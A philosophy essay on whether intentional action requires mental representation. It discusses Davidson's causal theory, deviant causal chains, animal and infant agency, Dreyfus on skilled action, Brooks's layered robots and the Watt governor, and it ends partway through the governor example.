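# Intentional Behaviour without Representations: Control, Information and the Criteria of Agency

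## Action, intention and representation: what the question is

An agent is a being or system that can act, and agency is the capacity to act, or the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers have mostly studied agency in adult human beings, who make plans, know what they are trying to do and can usually say so. But animals and babies also do much that looks purposeful. A bacterium swims towards sugar and a baby reaches for a toy, though it is far from obvious that either represents the sugar or the toy as a goal. Communication seems different, because telling somebody something on purpose seems to require some idea of what that person should do or think as a result.

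Representation seems to become necessary somewhere between the swimming and the telling, and people disagree about where. They also disagree about whether a creature that represents nothing could be an agent simply because it controls its behaviour and uses information. A creature controls its behaviour when it can, as a whole, start, guide, correct or stop what it does. It uses information when a difference in the world changes what it does because that difference signals something relevant to its goal. The starting point matters because, as Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency*, theorists who begin with human intentional action find it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds of action.

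Part of the disagreement is about the facts, and part arises because "action", "intention" and "representation" each have more than one use.

### Acting, intending and being about something

In the loosest sense, everything acts, as fire acts on the log it burns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry distinguishes this from the sense in which ants act when they build a nest, or a cat when it stalks a bird. The same distinction applies to the movements of a single body. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if you subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. If someone tickles a sleeper and her arm jerks upwards, the arm has moved but she has not done anything. Action is behaviour that the agent does, as opposed to movement that merely happens to it or in it.

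A common reply to Wittgenstein, and the core of the causal theory of action, is that an action has the right sort of mental cause, such as a desire or an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists three uses of "intention". Someone can intend to visit her sister next week, buy a ticket with the intention of visiting her, and hand over the money intentionally. Only the intention to visit next week has to exist before she acts. People can wave an arm intentionally without having planned to, and philosophers, usually crediting John Searle, call what they then have an "intention in action". This matters for animals and infants, because a rat with no plans for next week may still press a lever intentionally.

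Intentionality is the property of being about something or directed at it, and it is distinct from intention despite the similar spelling. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, which suggests a bow aimed at a target. Hopes, fears and beliefs all have intentionality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry explains, whereas an intention is one particular state of mind with a special role in producing action. For example, my belief that dinosaurs died out is about dinosaurs but involves no intention.

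Aboutness may itself involve two things. In *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, Steiner distinguishes a state's being directed at an object from its having content, which means presenting the object as being some way or other. Representationalists think that directedness reduces to content. Their opponents deny this and take directedness to be more basic. If directedness can occur without content, a bacterium's swimming could be directed at sugar although no state of the bacterium describes sugar, truly or falsely. If it cannot, the idea of goal-directed behaviour without representation is confused.

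Catching a ball shows how behaviour can fit a goal without a representation doing the work. A fielder might estimate where the ball started and how it is accelerating, calculate where it will land, and run there. Or she might run in such a way that the ball keeps appearing to move at constant velocity, which brings her to the right place without her ever working out where that is. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, uses the example to show how clever movement can take over from internal calculation. Both fielders catch the ball, and a spectator might see no difference. There is one, all the same: a fielder who had calculated the landing point could in principle shut her eyes and still run to it, and the other fielder would be lost. (Both of them presumably want to catch the ball. What the example removes is a representation of the landing place, not every representation the fielder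 might have.)

### What counts as a representation

On a fairly strict definition, a representation is an internal state that stands for something, guides behaviour by doing so, and can be wrong.

A representation must do more than stand for something, though that is the mark most people think of. The number of rings in a tree stump matches the number of years the tree lived, so a forester can learn the tree's age from it, but nothing in the tree uses the rings. Many theorists therefore hold, as Martínez reports, that a representation needs a consumer, a mechanism that uses it. The rings represent the tree's age to the forester, but they don't represent anything to the tree.

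Explaining how a state can misrepresent is harder than it looks. People often see faces in electric outlets. Suppose that a brain area responds to an outlet exactly as it responds to a face. If a state represents whatever reliably causes it, then this one represents "face or outlet" and is not mistaken. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that the response to the outlet counts as an error once we consider the task it serves, such as spotting other people. The most popular theories base this standard of error on biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is only to pump, so a heart that thumps without pumping is malfunctioning. On these theories, a state misrepresents when it fails to perform its function. Information, however, cannot be false in the usage that *Is there a future for AI without representation?*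 (2025) describes. Smoke informs us of fire because fire caused it, and a liar misrepresents the world rather than giving false information about it.

Not everybody accepts all three marks. Baker and colleagues sort existing uses of "representation" into three levels. At the loosest, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so your heart rate represents how excited you are. At the next, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. At the strictest, the system must actually use it. They do not rank the levels by correctness, and they allow that they might not agree on a single concept even among themselves. The mark of error is also disputed. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding included misrepresentation among her criteria for language-processing systems. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps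 conditions close to her others but drops that one, on the ground that an appeal to misrepresentation alone does not explain why a system failed.

There is also some evidence about how researchers use the word "represents". Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, gave 736 people short descriptions of brain recordings and asked how far they agreed that the activity "represents" the stimulus, "responds to" it, "carries information" about it, and so on. Elsewhere in the survey, an overwhelming majority said that cognition involves representations. But when judging particular cases, neuroscientists and psychologists were on average neutral about "represents" and agreed much more with "responds to". Learning that the brain area fed into a wider network for recognising faces made no detectable difference to their use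 of "represents". They were also unwilling to say that a face area had misrepresented anything when it responded once to a house, though philosophers were less unwilling.

Favela and Machery suggest reforming the concept of representation, or perhaps abandoning it. Richmond (2023) replies in a commentary that the survey's design does not suit that conclusion, which also depends on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work. The reply seems right at least about the house example, because one stray response could be noise, and a careful scientist might decline to call it an error for that reason alone. Still, the survey establishes that nobody can settle a dispute about infants or bacteria by appealing to what "representation" means in the laboratory.

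The strict definition of representation is more useful for the question of agency. If carrying information were enough for representation, every creature that responds to its surroundings would represent them, and the definition alone would rule out agency without representation.

### Representing the world and representing a mind

The claim that communication needs representation can mean only that the communicator must represent something, such as the toy she is pointing at, or it can mean that she must represent what another person believes, wants or intends. The second is metarepresentation, the representation of a representation. Sperber, in *Metarepresentations in an Evolutionary Perspective*, adds that one must represent the content of the other representation. "Bill had a thought" doesn't meet this condition because it leaves out the content of the thought, which "Bill thought that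 the house was on fire" includes.

Sperber uses a story about two early humans, Mary and Peter, to show how much can separate the two readings. Mary picks berries, unaware that Peter is watching, and he concludes that she believes they are edible. She is simply acting, and only Peter has a metarepresentation. Next, Mary knows that he is watching and means him to draw that conclusion, so she has an intention about his beliefs. Then Peter notices this intention, though she does not know that he has noticed. Then Mary wants him to notice it. Finally, Peter recognises that she wants him to notice, perhaps because she catches his eye and picks the berries rather formally. According to Sperber, only this last stage is communication proper, and Peter's belief now has four layers: Mary intends him to believe that she intends him to believe that the berries are edible. This account draws on the philosopher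 Paul Grice's analysis of meaning.

One can grant that an infant represents a toy and still be very far from granting all that. Sperber imagines an intermediate case, an animal that detects that another wants to mate and registers this with a single unstructured symbol. It would have a very rudimentary kind of metarepresentation, limited to a short, fixed list of contents. Much animal signalling may need no metarepresentation at all. An alarm call can frighten the hearer and make it flee without the hearer ever recognising that the call has a meaning.

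### Three claims and five cases

Those who think that agency can do without representation defend claims of very different strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry separates them as follows:

1. Some non-human beings are agents and have no representational mental states.
2. Many instances of human agency can and should be explained without ascribing such states.
3. All instances of agency, human agency included, can and should be explained without ascribing them.

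These three claims are easy to confuse. An argument that bacteria are agents does not show that a jazz pianist improvises without representations, and a good account of the pianist does not show that someone could plan a career without them. The claim about non-human beings also concerns what those agents have inside them, whereas the other two concern what a good explanation has to mention, and an explanation might leave out something that is there.

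A defender of the causal theory can also accept, with little change to her view, that some agents lack representations. She need only limit the theory to intentional agency, the kind that involves beliefs, desires and intentions, and accept that simpler kinds exist. She cannot answer the claim about all agency in this way.

Five cases bring out where people's intuitions divide.

- A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold. Its behaviour fits a goal, but the goal seems to belong to whoever built it or set the dial.
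- A bacterium swims towards sugar. Here no one has set a dial, and the swimming keeps the bacterium itself alive, which is why some theorists credit it with "minimal agency", a kind that requires no mental states. To others it is just chemistry.
- A rat presses a lever for food. It may be pressing because it expects food, or because pressing has paid off in the past and the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. The press looks the same either way.
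- An infant reaches for a toy. Most people will say that the infant is trying to get it; they part ways over what the trying consists in. Vedeler (2015), in *Intentionality during Infancy and Early Childhood, Development of*, contrasts explanations that appeal to goal representations with a dynamic systems approach, which studies how behaviour changes over time and need not assume any.
- The same infant points at the toy for an adult. Now success depends on another person. Perhaps the infant wants the adult to notice something, and perhaps it has merely found that an outstretched finger tends to bring toys.

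The thermostat is a problem for the view that representation distinguishes agents from other things. In an old-fashioned model, a metal strip bends with the temperature and the bend works a switch. The bend stands for the temperature, guides what the device does by standing for it, and can be wrong, at least if a function that comes from a designer counts. A match held near the strip, for example, will keep the heating off in a freezing room. The strip represents the temperature and not the goal, but the setting of the dial looks like a fair candidate for representing the goal, since Martínez notes that many theorists recognise representations whose function is to get something done as well as ones that inform. If this is right, representation is not enough to make something an agent. If the theorists of minimal agency are right about the bacterium, it is not necessary either.

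### Agents that cannot say why

If you ask a man why he is standing on a chair, he may say that he is changing a light bulb. He could be lying or mistaken, but his answer gives us a goal to check against what he does next, whereas a rat or an infant can't tell us what it is trying to do.

Donald Davidson, the philosopher who did most to establish the causal theory, held that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs, and that beliefs and desires require language. He concluded that animals do not act intentionally. Few people now deny that animals are agents. One reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action sets out, is that infants also lack language, and if they are not agents of any kind, it is hard to see what full human agency could develop from. That is a good reason to reject Davidson's criterion, but it does not supply a replacement. Because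 animals and infants cannot report their intentions, we have to find a criterion in their behaviour or in the mechanism that produces it.

Instrumentalists about representation, of whom Daniel Dennett is the best known, think it appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. Realists require actual inner states with content. They worry that people ascribe minds very freely; in a well-known study from 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers describe even animated objects in terms of desires and beliefs. Instrumentalists can answer that their test is how well a description predicts behaviour, not how easily people come up with it. But competing explanations often predict behaviour equally well. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that a plausible explanation by desire, which represents its object, can sometimes be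 replaced by an equally good explanation by a drive, which need not represent its object.

Examining the mechanism does not resolve the difficulty, because a brain can contain information that it does not use. Baker and colleagues stress this point about decoding, in which researchers train a simple program to identify some feature of the world from recorded brain activity. If the program can identify the location of food from a rat's brain activity, that activity contains the information in a form the rat might use. To find out whether the rat does use it, researchers have to disrupt the activity and see whether the rat has trouble finding the food.

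## The view that intentional action must be caused by representations

The case for representation is easiest to make for human beings, because we usually explain what people do by citing what they want and believe. Davidson's causal theory takes these explanations literally. Someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. The attitude is often a desire, but it can be a sense of duty or a passing whim. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, whose first essay dates from 1963, Davidson (2001) calls the attitude and the belief together the "primary reason" for the action. The primary reason causes the action and also rationalises it, which means that it shows what counted in favour of the action from the agent's point of view.

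The attitude and the belief could not explain the action if they represented nothing. Suppose a man boards a plane marked "London" because he wants to fly to London, England, but the plane is going to London, Ontario. As Davidson points out, he intentionally boards a plane marked "London" but does not intentionally board a plane bound for Ontario, even though these are the same act. What he does intentionally depends on his mistaken belief about where the plane is going. If we could mention only the plane's real destination, we could not explain why he boarded it.

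The theory doesn't require an agent to think through her reasons before acting. When a cook adds sage to a stew to improve the taste, she need only have attitudes from which she could have concluded that adding sage was a good idea, if she had been aware of them and had had time to reason. So the theory can cover quick and habitual actions, as long as the agent has such attitudes.

### Anscombe's question and Davidson's "because"

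In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. If you ask a man why he is tapping his foot and he says that he hadn't noticed, he is rejecting the question rather than giving a bad reason. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, stresses that the insight this account promises does not come from mental states and causes. Anscombe saw a danger of circularity, since it is hard to say which sense of "Why?" she means without already relying on the idea of a reason for acting.

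This account need not exclude creatures that cannot answer questions. In a passage that *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (2020) quotes, Anscombe allows that animals have intentions although they have no distinct way of expressing them. In her view, a cat stalking a bird may have an intention even though its movements hardly express one, any more than a car's stalling expresses the fact that it is about to stop.

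Davidson agreed that a reason makes sense of an action by fitting it into a larger pattern. When we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal, we understand the movement better. But he might approach a turn, know that he ought to signal and how to do it, and then raise his arm to wave to a friend. He would have a reason to raise his arm, and he would raise it, but not because of that reason. Davidson proposed that the missing "because" is causal, as in "the bridge collapsed because of a structural defect". He acknowledged that this is partly an argument from the lack of alternatives. Causation would explain the connection between a reason and an action, which he thought his opponents had left mysterious.

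Davidson's opponents objected that people know their own reasons without gathering evidence, which is not how we normally learn about causes. Davidson answered that people can be wrong about their reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive made her do it.

Another objection was that causes involve laws, and no law links having a reason with acting on it. He replied that the law need not use the words in which we describe the cause and the effect. A hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, but we shouldn't expect a law linking events described in those ways. The law behind an action might belong to neurology or physics. This answers the objection well, but it leaves a problem for anyone who thinks that what a belief represents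 affects what its owner does. If the only law is physical, what the belief represents may have made no difference to the action.

### The climber and "the right way"

Behaviour can be caused by the right attitudes without being intentional. In Davidson's best-known example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They rationalise letting go and they cause it, yet he does not let go intentionally. Later writers often have the climber's intention unnerve him, but in the original he may never have chosen to let go. The philosopher Bill Brewer says that the belief and the desire provide *a* reason for what the climber does, but are not why he does it.

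Philosophers call this "basic deviance", because the causal chain goes wrong before the agent has done anything. In "consequential deviance", the agent does act, but gets what she wanted by a fluke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a nephew who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who happens to be the uncle. Davidson discusses a gunman whose shot misses his victim but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

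The philosopher David Armstrong suggested a condition that addresses the pig example. The result must come about roughly as the agent's practical reasoning laid it out. For example, he pulls the trigger, the gun fires, and the bullet hits the victim. The agent must therefore represent some of the steps as well as the goal, so that we can compare what happened with what he had in mind.

But the suggestion does not help with the climber, because what goes wrong happens inside him. We might also require his want and belief to first produce a further want, to loosen his hold. We would then need to know how they produced this further want and how it loosened his hold, and nerves could interfere at either point. Davidson concluded that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", and despaired of spelling out what that way is.

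A common suggestion is that the right way involves guidance. *Intentional agency* (O'Brien 2019) describes defenders of the causal theory who hold that psychological states must guide a movement as it unfolds, not merely set it off. The climber's nerves do not guide his movement. If his glove had frozen to the rope, his trembling would not have led him to work it free, whereas a man letting go on purpose would have tried something else. The idea was familiar to Davidson, who observed that someone driving a car or swimming the Hellespont adjusts what he does as information about it comes in.

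Guidance helps the causal theory but weakens the view that representation is what matters. If letting go differs from losing one's grip because the agent steers only the first, then a creature that steers its movements without beliefs or desires also starts to look like an agent. Harry Frankfurt, for example, made guidance rather than causal history the mark of action. Defenders of the representational view therefore have to say which kinds of steering require representation.

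### From reflexes to self-awareness

Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, offer an answer that starts from simple animals. They ask what a creature must have for us to explain its behaviour by its beliefs and desires, and they distinguish several levels. Unlike Dennett, they hold that these levels exist in the creature itself, whether or not anyone finds the description useful.

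The simplest behaviour involves no representation. When some animals move towards light, their receptors turn the light into a signal that drives the movement, so the movement is a mere reflex. Representation begins when the animal adds something to what its senses supply. A chicken that takes a certain silhouette in the sky for a hawk has added something to the shape it sees, so it can be mistaken. This condition neatly excludes the old-fashioned thermostat, because its metal strip adds nothing to what it detects.

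The chicken's representation is "cued", meaning that something present prompts it. Cued representations can support quite clever behaviour. For example, when a mouse disappears behind one side of a curtain, a cat can predict that it will come out at the other. The cat can't see the mouse, but the mouse is there and prompted the prediction.

"Detached" representations can be active when their objects are absent. A rat in a maze seems to have a map on which it can locate food that is far away. Brinck and Gärdenfors cite the psychologist Edward Tolman, who collected evidence from the 1930s on that rats find the best paths through mazes. The rat's map still depends on a real place, but a chimpanzee can represent a tool that does not exist yet. It walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig and peels the leaves from it to make a stick for catching termites. The stick could not have prompted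 this behaviour because it had not been made, and the chimpanzee might not even have found a twig.

An animal's detached representations make up its "inner world", a model in which it can try out actions before performing them. An animal with only cued representations has to proceed by trial and error, which is dangerous. The model has to be fairly accurate, or a monkey, for example, might jump for a branch that isn't there.

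The model is also useless unless the animal can find itself in it. If Liz Taylor knows that Liz Taylor has a dental appointment at noon on the 1st of April, she will still miss it unless she knows that she is Liz Taylor and that today is the 1st. The rat, similarly, must represent its own present location on its map, or it would not know where to start. Brinck and Gärdenfors call this "indexical self-awareness" and hold that there is no agency without it. It is a modest ability. They doubt that the rat can imagine being anywhere else, and in Jean Piaget's experiments young children could not do much better. Asked to draw what a doll sees from the far side of three model mountains, they drew the view from their own seats. (Piaget thought that children overcame this at about seven; later research puts it much earlier.)

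The highest level requires detached self-awareness, the ability to represent oneself in ways the current situation does not dictate. Someone who expects to lose her job can think about what she would do afterwards. She can also plan for a team she belongs to, or for needs she does not have yet. Apes plan because they are hungry or frightened now, and Brinck and Gärdenfors wrote in 1999 that only humans seemed able to plan for tomorrow's hunger.

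On this account, agency requires indexical self-awareness, but a creature acquires that awareness by interacting with its surroundings, which sounds like acting. Brinck and Gärdenfors avoid this circularity by holding that the early interaction need not involve representations and so does not presuppose agency. An opponent will ask why this interaction isn't already agency. A baby who bats at a mobile, with little idea yet of where she is in relation to it, seems to be acting, and their definition is the main reason to deny it.

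### Acting now for next month

Squirrels store food for the winter, but Brinck and Gärdenfors say that this is not planning because it is instinctive and the squirrel represents no goal. If they are right, acting now for the sake of a later time does not by itself require representation, so the argument from planning must depend on something that squirrels lack.

One candidate is commitment, which Michael Bratman emphasised in his work on planning. Desires come and go, but someone who has settled on a plan does not reconsider it without good reason. Many philosophers now conclude that an intention is a distinct state, not just a desire combined with a belief. Davidson moved in the same direction. In 1963 he denied that the intention with which someone acts is a state of any kind, but by the 1970s he thought intending was the basic notion, since a person can intend to build a squirrel house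 and never do anything about it.

Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, turns this into an argument for representation. Suppose you decide to take a holiday sometime in April, somewhere with beautiful beaches. Something in you has to connect that decision with what you do weeks later, when your circumstances may have changed. It must also let you fill in the plan by choosing a place, then dates and a flight. A state that represents the holiday would do both.

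Schlosser then goes through the alternatives:

- Affordances, the opportunities for action that one directly perceives, belong to one's present surroundings, and you cannot perceive the beach from your desk.
- You might relive your earlier deliberation whenever the plan calls for action. But someone who gets up early to catch a plane doesn't have to remind herself why she is travelling.
- Habit cannot be the answer if you have never taken such a holiday before. Even if every step is habitual, from calling the taxi to boarding the plane, the combination may be new.
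- Other dispositions do better. If you decide to invite a friend to dinner when you see her at work, perhaps you have simply acquired a disposition to speak when you see her. But no particular behaviour corresponds to "some place with beautiful beaches".
- Some theorists appeal to skills that people first learn socially and then internalise, as when a child stops counting on her fingers. Others appeal to dynamical systems theory, which uses differential equations to describe an agent and its environment as one coupled system. In both cases something in the agent must last from the decision to the holiday, and Schlosser argues that it will be either a disposition, which is not enough, or a representation.

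The treatment of dispositions is the most vulnerable part of the argument. Someone who intends to take a beach holiday might have acquired a set of dispositions, such as to look up fares and to turn down invitations for April. I think the best reply is that these dispositions have only their bearing on the holiday in common. Someone who turns down an invitation because it clashes with their plan has to take account of the plan.

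Schlosser claims that nobody has come close to giving a non-representational explanation, without claiming to have proved that one is impossible. That seems fair. But the argument is about creatures that make plans, so it has no consequences for an infant who has none. It does have some consequences for what planning creatures do without planning, since even a person who whistles on a whim, or copes skilfully with traffic, usually does so in a way that fits her other intentions.

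### What mistakes are supposed to show

In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski try to base a general argument on the fact that agents make mistakes. They aim to show that fallible rational agents must really have inner states with content, whereas they count Davidson among those who relied on rationality in ascribing beliefs but avoided realism about them.

Alice is waiting at a bus stop that is only a pole, with no timetable. She remembers that the bus to her university usually comes at 9:05. She does not know that the company cancelled the service yesterday. The argument then runs as follows:

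1. Alice is instrumentally rational, meaning that she chooses suitable means to her goals.
2. If she is instrumentally rational and represents her situation adequately, she will choose means that are likely to work.
3. She has chosen means that are not likely to work.
4. So either she is not instrumentally rational or she does not represent her situation adequately.
5. So she does not represent her situation adequately.

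This argument is valid, but Alice would also fail to represent her situation adequately if she represented nothing at all. To conclude that she has a false belief, we need to add that nothing else could explain why a rational person is sitting at that stop. This is very plausible in Alice's case, because she would presumably leave as soon as somebody told her about the cancellation. Bielecka and Miłkowski also describe a dog that searches the garden for a bone that its owner has already taken away. Here a rival explanation is easier to think of. For example, the sight of the garden may now set off the searching. Bielecka and Miłkowski would reply that their opponents must provide such explanations and show that on those explanations the animal is still rational.

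Bielecka and Miłkowski's argument about learning is stronger. A creature that learns from its mistakes doesn't just try something else after failing. It becomes more successful, and on their account this is because its representations become more accurate. This also gives them a way to exclude simple devices. A Watt governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed by responding to changes in the speed, but it can't detect errors in its own measurement. A controller that compared two independent speed indicators could detect such errors, and would be a better candidate for having representations. Bielecka and Miłkowski concede that an organism can follow a chemical gradient, and succeed or fail at it, without representing anything.

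The correction need not be conscious. In experiments, people can learn to hold back a response to a masked signal, a stimulus presented so that they are not aware of it. They change what they do but cannot say why. Bielecka and Miłkowski take this as evidence that mechanisms inside a person can misrepresent her situation, and correct the error, without her having any belief about it. If they are right, an agent's inability to report a representation is no evidence that she lacks it.

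### Does the view ask too much of animals and infants?

Davidson's own version of the causal theory is the most demanding, because he tied belief and desire to language. Bielecka and Miłkowski report that he did so partly because he thought a creature can only truly be in error if it recognises the error. The philosopher Tyler Burge criticised Davidson's position as over-intellectual and possibly question-begging. Thinking "I was wrong" may well require language, but a creature can also recognise an error by adjusting to it, which does not seem to. Solitary animals, for example, learn from their mistakes.

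Content does not have to be linguistic either. Brinck and Gärdenfors hold that a representation can carry information without words or even concepts, and their chicken can be wrong about whether a hawk is overhead without having a word for "hawk". This seems to me enough to separate the causal theory from Davidson's view of language. The theory requires states that can be wrong and that bear on what to do, but it does not require Davidson's further conditions on having such states.

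The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a harder demand, that the agent be able to combine the contents of its states in something like an inference. An animal might have the states but lack this ability. O'Brien illustrates the differences with three imaginary cases. In the first, registering nectar directly triggers a bee's flight, so the bee keeps trying to reach the nectar however much evidence it has that something is in the way. In the second, a cat stalking a pigeon notices a large dog, gives up and lies down in the sun to wait until the dog has gone. Unlike the bee, the cat has a desire that new information can hold in check. In the third, a child reaches for an apple but stops because she thinks it would be wrong to take her friend's apple. She treats a fact as a reason, which the cat does not. O'Brien doubts that the bee is an intentional agent but suggests that the cat and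 the child both are.

It is reasonable to limit the causal theory to intentional agency and explain the bee's behaviour some other way, but this makes the theory less interesting unless we have independent reason to think that the kinds of agency differ. Without such a reason, "intentional agency needs representation" might only mean that we reserve the word "intentional" for agents that have representations.

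Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, gives an independent reason. Ashwin buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. They might do so because she likes lilies, or because she appreciates any flowers, even though she dislikes lilies. "Mentalists", among whom Butterfill places Davidson, say that Ashwin's state of mind determines which of these considerations is the reason for which he acts. "Teleologists" say that the function of his action determines this. On Ruth Millikan's version of the teleologist view, which Butterfill simplifies, Sarah's liking lilies is the reason if past purchases of this kind cheered people up because those people liked lilies.

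Butterfill argues that these theories, which philosophers usually treat as competing accounts of the same thing, are each right about a different kind of action. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may run without knowing whether she is trying to reach it in time or to get the driver to notice her and wait. She has a purpose, and one of these considerations may in fact explain her running, but she isn't aware of it as a reason. Her action is unreflective and based on information. By contrast, people who act for reasons in the full sense act partly because they see something as a reason.

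Two examples are meant to show that neither theory covers everything. Experiments in which rats press levers for sugar solution suggest to Butterfill that rats act purposively, although it is unlikely that they think about their reasons. That counts against the Mentalist. Against the Teleologist, he imagines that Tom overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha, knowing perfectly well that bad driving won't impress her. Tom's action has a purpose and is irrational by his own lights. But for the Teleologist an agent's reasons are conditions under which the action normally succeeds, so they always favour it, and there is no place for the consideration that makes Tom irrational. (One could resist this by saying that Tom's real purpose is to show off, which he achieves.)

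The distinction also applies to the climber example. According to Butterfill, "in the right way" is only a label for whatever makes the content of a belief the agent's reason for acting. A Teleologist can explain this connection by the action's function and a Mentalist by the agent's awareness of reasons, so the phrase favours neither view.

Butterfill's unreflective actions can still involve representation. His Teleologist and his Mentalist agree that when an agent acts on information, it has acquired beliefs or some other informational states. Otherwise it would be a miracle that the information could still help after its source had disappeared. The rat at the lever may therefore represent a good deal, but it can press with a purpose without understanding why it should.

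## The view that much action needs no representation

Butterfill's rat has some informational state that lasts after its source has gone. Some philosophers and roboticists think that much behaviour, including much skilled human action, doesn't need even that. Most of them accept that people sometimes represent goals, for instance when planning a holiday, but think it is a mistake to explain everything else we do in the same way.

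### The tennis swing

Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, takes this view from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and supports it by describing how an adult learns a skill. A novice driver follows rules, such as shifting to second gear when the speedometer needle points to ten miles an hour. With experience she also goes by the sound of the engine. Later she notices so much that she has to choose a plan to know what to ignore. A proficient driver who comes to a curve on a rainy day simply sees that she is going too fast, but she still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. An expert does one or the other without having to decide. Similarly, a chess grandmaster can play at five to ten seconds a move, with hardly any time to compare alternatives, without getting much worse.

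Dreyfus thinks that the expert has stopped using the novice's rules, and is not just following them very quickly. Experience has taught her to distinguish more and more kinds of situation, each with its own response. What she has learned affects how the road looks to her, and she does not consult a stored description. Dreyfus uses simulated neural networks as a model of how this could work. Training changes the strengths of the connections between a network's units, so past examples affect its response to a new one, although the network cannot retrieve any of those examples.

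Representations of the goal are harder to do without than memories. Learners improve by noticing that a response has not worked, which seems to require representing the goal. Dreyfus answers with Merleau-Ponty's idea of "maximal grip", the body's tendency to improve its hold on a situation. Someone looking at a picture in a gallery moves back or forward until she sees it well, without first working out the best distance. An expert tennis player absorbed in the game feels as if the game were drawing her arm into position. She senses that something is slightly off and moves to reduce that feeling. According to Dreyfus, she could not represent the final position of arm and racket even if she tried, because she doesn't know what it is. He compares the swing to the formation of a soap bubble, in which each bit of soap responds to the forces around it and the final spherical shape plays no causal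 role.

In the game of "hot" and "cold", the searcher need not know where the hidden object is, but the person giving the clues must. Dreyfus finds in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman a mechanism that needs no such person. When a rabbit meets a familiar kind of situation, its brain activity enters a sort of landscape, with valleys formed by the rabbit's past successes and failures. The activity tends to run towards the bottom of the nearest valley, and the rabbit makes the movements that take it there. The slope supplies the direction at every point, so nothing has to represent the bottom, just as a river flows downhill without representing the lowest point.

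Is the tennis player still an agent if the game draws the movement out of her? Searle thought that when I move my arm, I experience my intention as causing the movement, and that this experience is missing when an electrode in my brain moves it. Dreyfus replies that the electrode compels me, whereas the tennis player lets the game move her and could stop if she wanted to. Requiring that the agent be able to stop also excludes Davidson's climber, who presumably cannot stop his hold from loosening. It makes agency depend on control rather than on what the agent has in mind. However, it isn't obvious what "could stop if she wanted to" means for a rabbit.

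The argument is weakest where it moves from what skilled action feels like to what produces it. A player may represent the racket's position without being aware of doing so, as the experiments with masked signals suggest. Dreyfus therefore needs Freeman's account of how the brain produces skilled action. But a valley in Freeman's landscape exists because of past dealings with things of a certain kind, and it guides movement for that reason. It can also be the wrong valley for the situation, for example when the ball has more spin than it seems to have. Dreyfus himself allows that one could call it a representation in a very weak sense. His case is much stronger against sentence-like descriptions that the player consults. Even an expert can usually say that she was trying to return the ball, so the example is better evidence that she doesn't represent the details of her swing than that she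 doesn't represent her goal.

### The world as its own model

Traditional robots built a model of their surroundings, used it to plan, and then acted. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, describes robots whose control systems he divided into layers, each connecting sensing directly to acting. In one example, the lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander about, and a third made it explore. All the layers ran at once, and a higher layer could override a lower one. No central part of the robot contained a model of its surroundings.

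If someone moves a chair, a traditional robot has to update its model before it can plan properly, whereas a robot like Brooks's senses the chair wherever it now is. Brooks called this using "the world as its own model". His robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices, where people move chairs.

Brooks's title suggests a more sweeping claim than he wanted to make. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes a later paper in which Brooks complains that critics had misread him. He had rejected explicit representations of goals, as well as the traditional schemes, which need an internal item for each object in the world. But he allowed partial models of the world.

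The rejection of explicit goals matters more for the question of agency. Someone watching the robot would say it was trying not to hit anything, although no part of it represented this as a goal. Behaviour can therefore fit a goal, and keep fitting it as the room changes, without an explicit representation of that goal. This doesn't show that the goal is the robot's own, since one could say, as with the thermostat, that it belongs to the engineer who chose the layers.

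### What the governor's arms do

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder's main example was a much older machine, the Watt governor. A steam engine speeds up and slows down as its fire and its load vary. To keep the speed steady, James Watt attached a vertical spindle that turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

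In a paper of 1995, van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computational governor. The computational governor measures the engine's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it, and starts again. Watt's governor does the same job without any of these steps. For a given engine speed, the following equation describes how its arms move:

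d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, and the left-hand side is the acceleration of that angle. The engine's speed is ω and n is the gearing constant, so the spindle turns at speed nω. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning. The second is the effect of gravity pulling the arms back down, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the arms. The third is friction in the hinges, whose strength is r. Without friction, the arms would keep swinging past their resting place.

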